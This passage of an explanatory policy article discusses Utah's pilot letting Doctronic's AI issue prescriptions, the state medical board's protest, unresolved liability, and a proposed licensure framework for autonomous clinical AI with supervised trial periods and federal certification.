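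The pilot also shows how a state can let patients choose a doctor while weakening other forms of control. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after it was made. Eleven of its 14 members signed a letter of protest, and the board called for the pilot's suspension. The state kept the pilot going and later formed a working group with the board. It is also unclear who is responsible for mistakes. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for the AI, but law professor Michelle Mello told Marketplace that courts have not settled whether the company has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription.

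Utah signed the 12-month agreement in October 2025, according to Open Minds. The state expanded the program in October 2026 with three more pilots, including one for first prescriptions of acne treatments, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). A first prescription is a harder test than a renewal because no doctor has already chosen the drug for that patient.

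### Licensing the software

Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel propose a national version of such gradual permission in *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (2026). Bergman told Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, that an AI would first have to score at least as well as the median recent human test-taker on all three parts of the US medical licensing exam and any relevant specialty exams. It would then treat a set number of patients while doctors reviewed its cases. If it did well enough, it would receive a license for a defined range of tasks in the same setting, renewable every one or two years. It would hand cases outside that range to a person.

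A new federal office would certify the software, and the institution using it would be responsible for the results. Bergman wants states to leave judgments of clinical competence to this office so that standards don't vary from state to state. ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act*, a model bill for state legislatures, would instead have states license autonomous AI as a new kind of healthcare provider.

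The supervised period partly addresses the problem of knowing in advance whether an algorithm is better, since doctors would check the AI on the clinic's own patients. But the exam standard compares the AI with a typical test-taker, which may be too strict in some places and too lenient in others. Patients at a rural clinic that has lost its doctors could be much better off with an AI somewhat below the median than with a wait of several weeks. In a hospital with excellent specialists, a licensed AI could still give patients worse care than they now receive.
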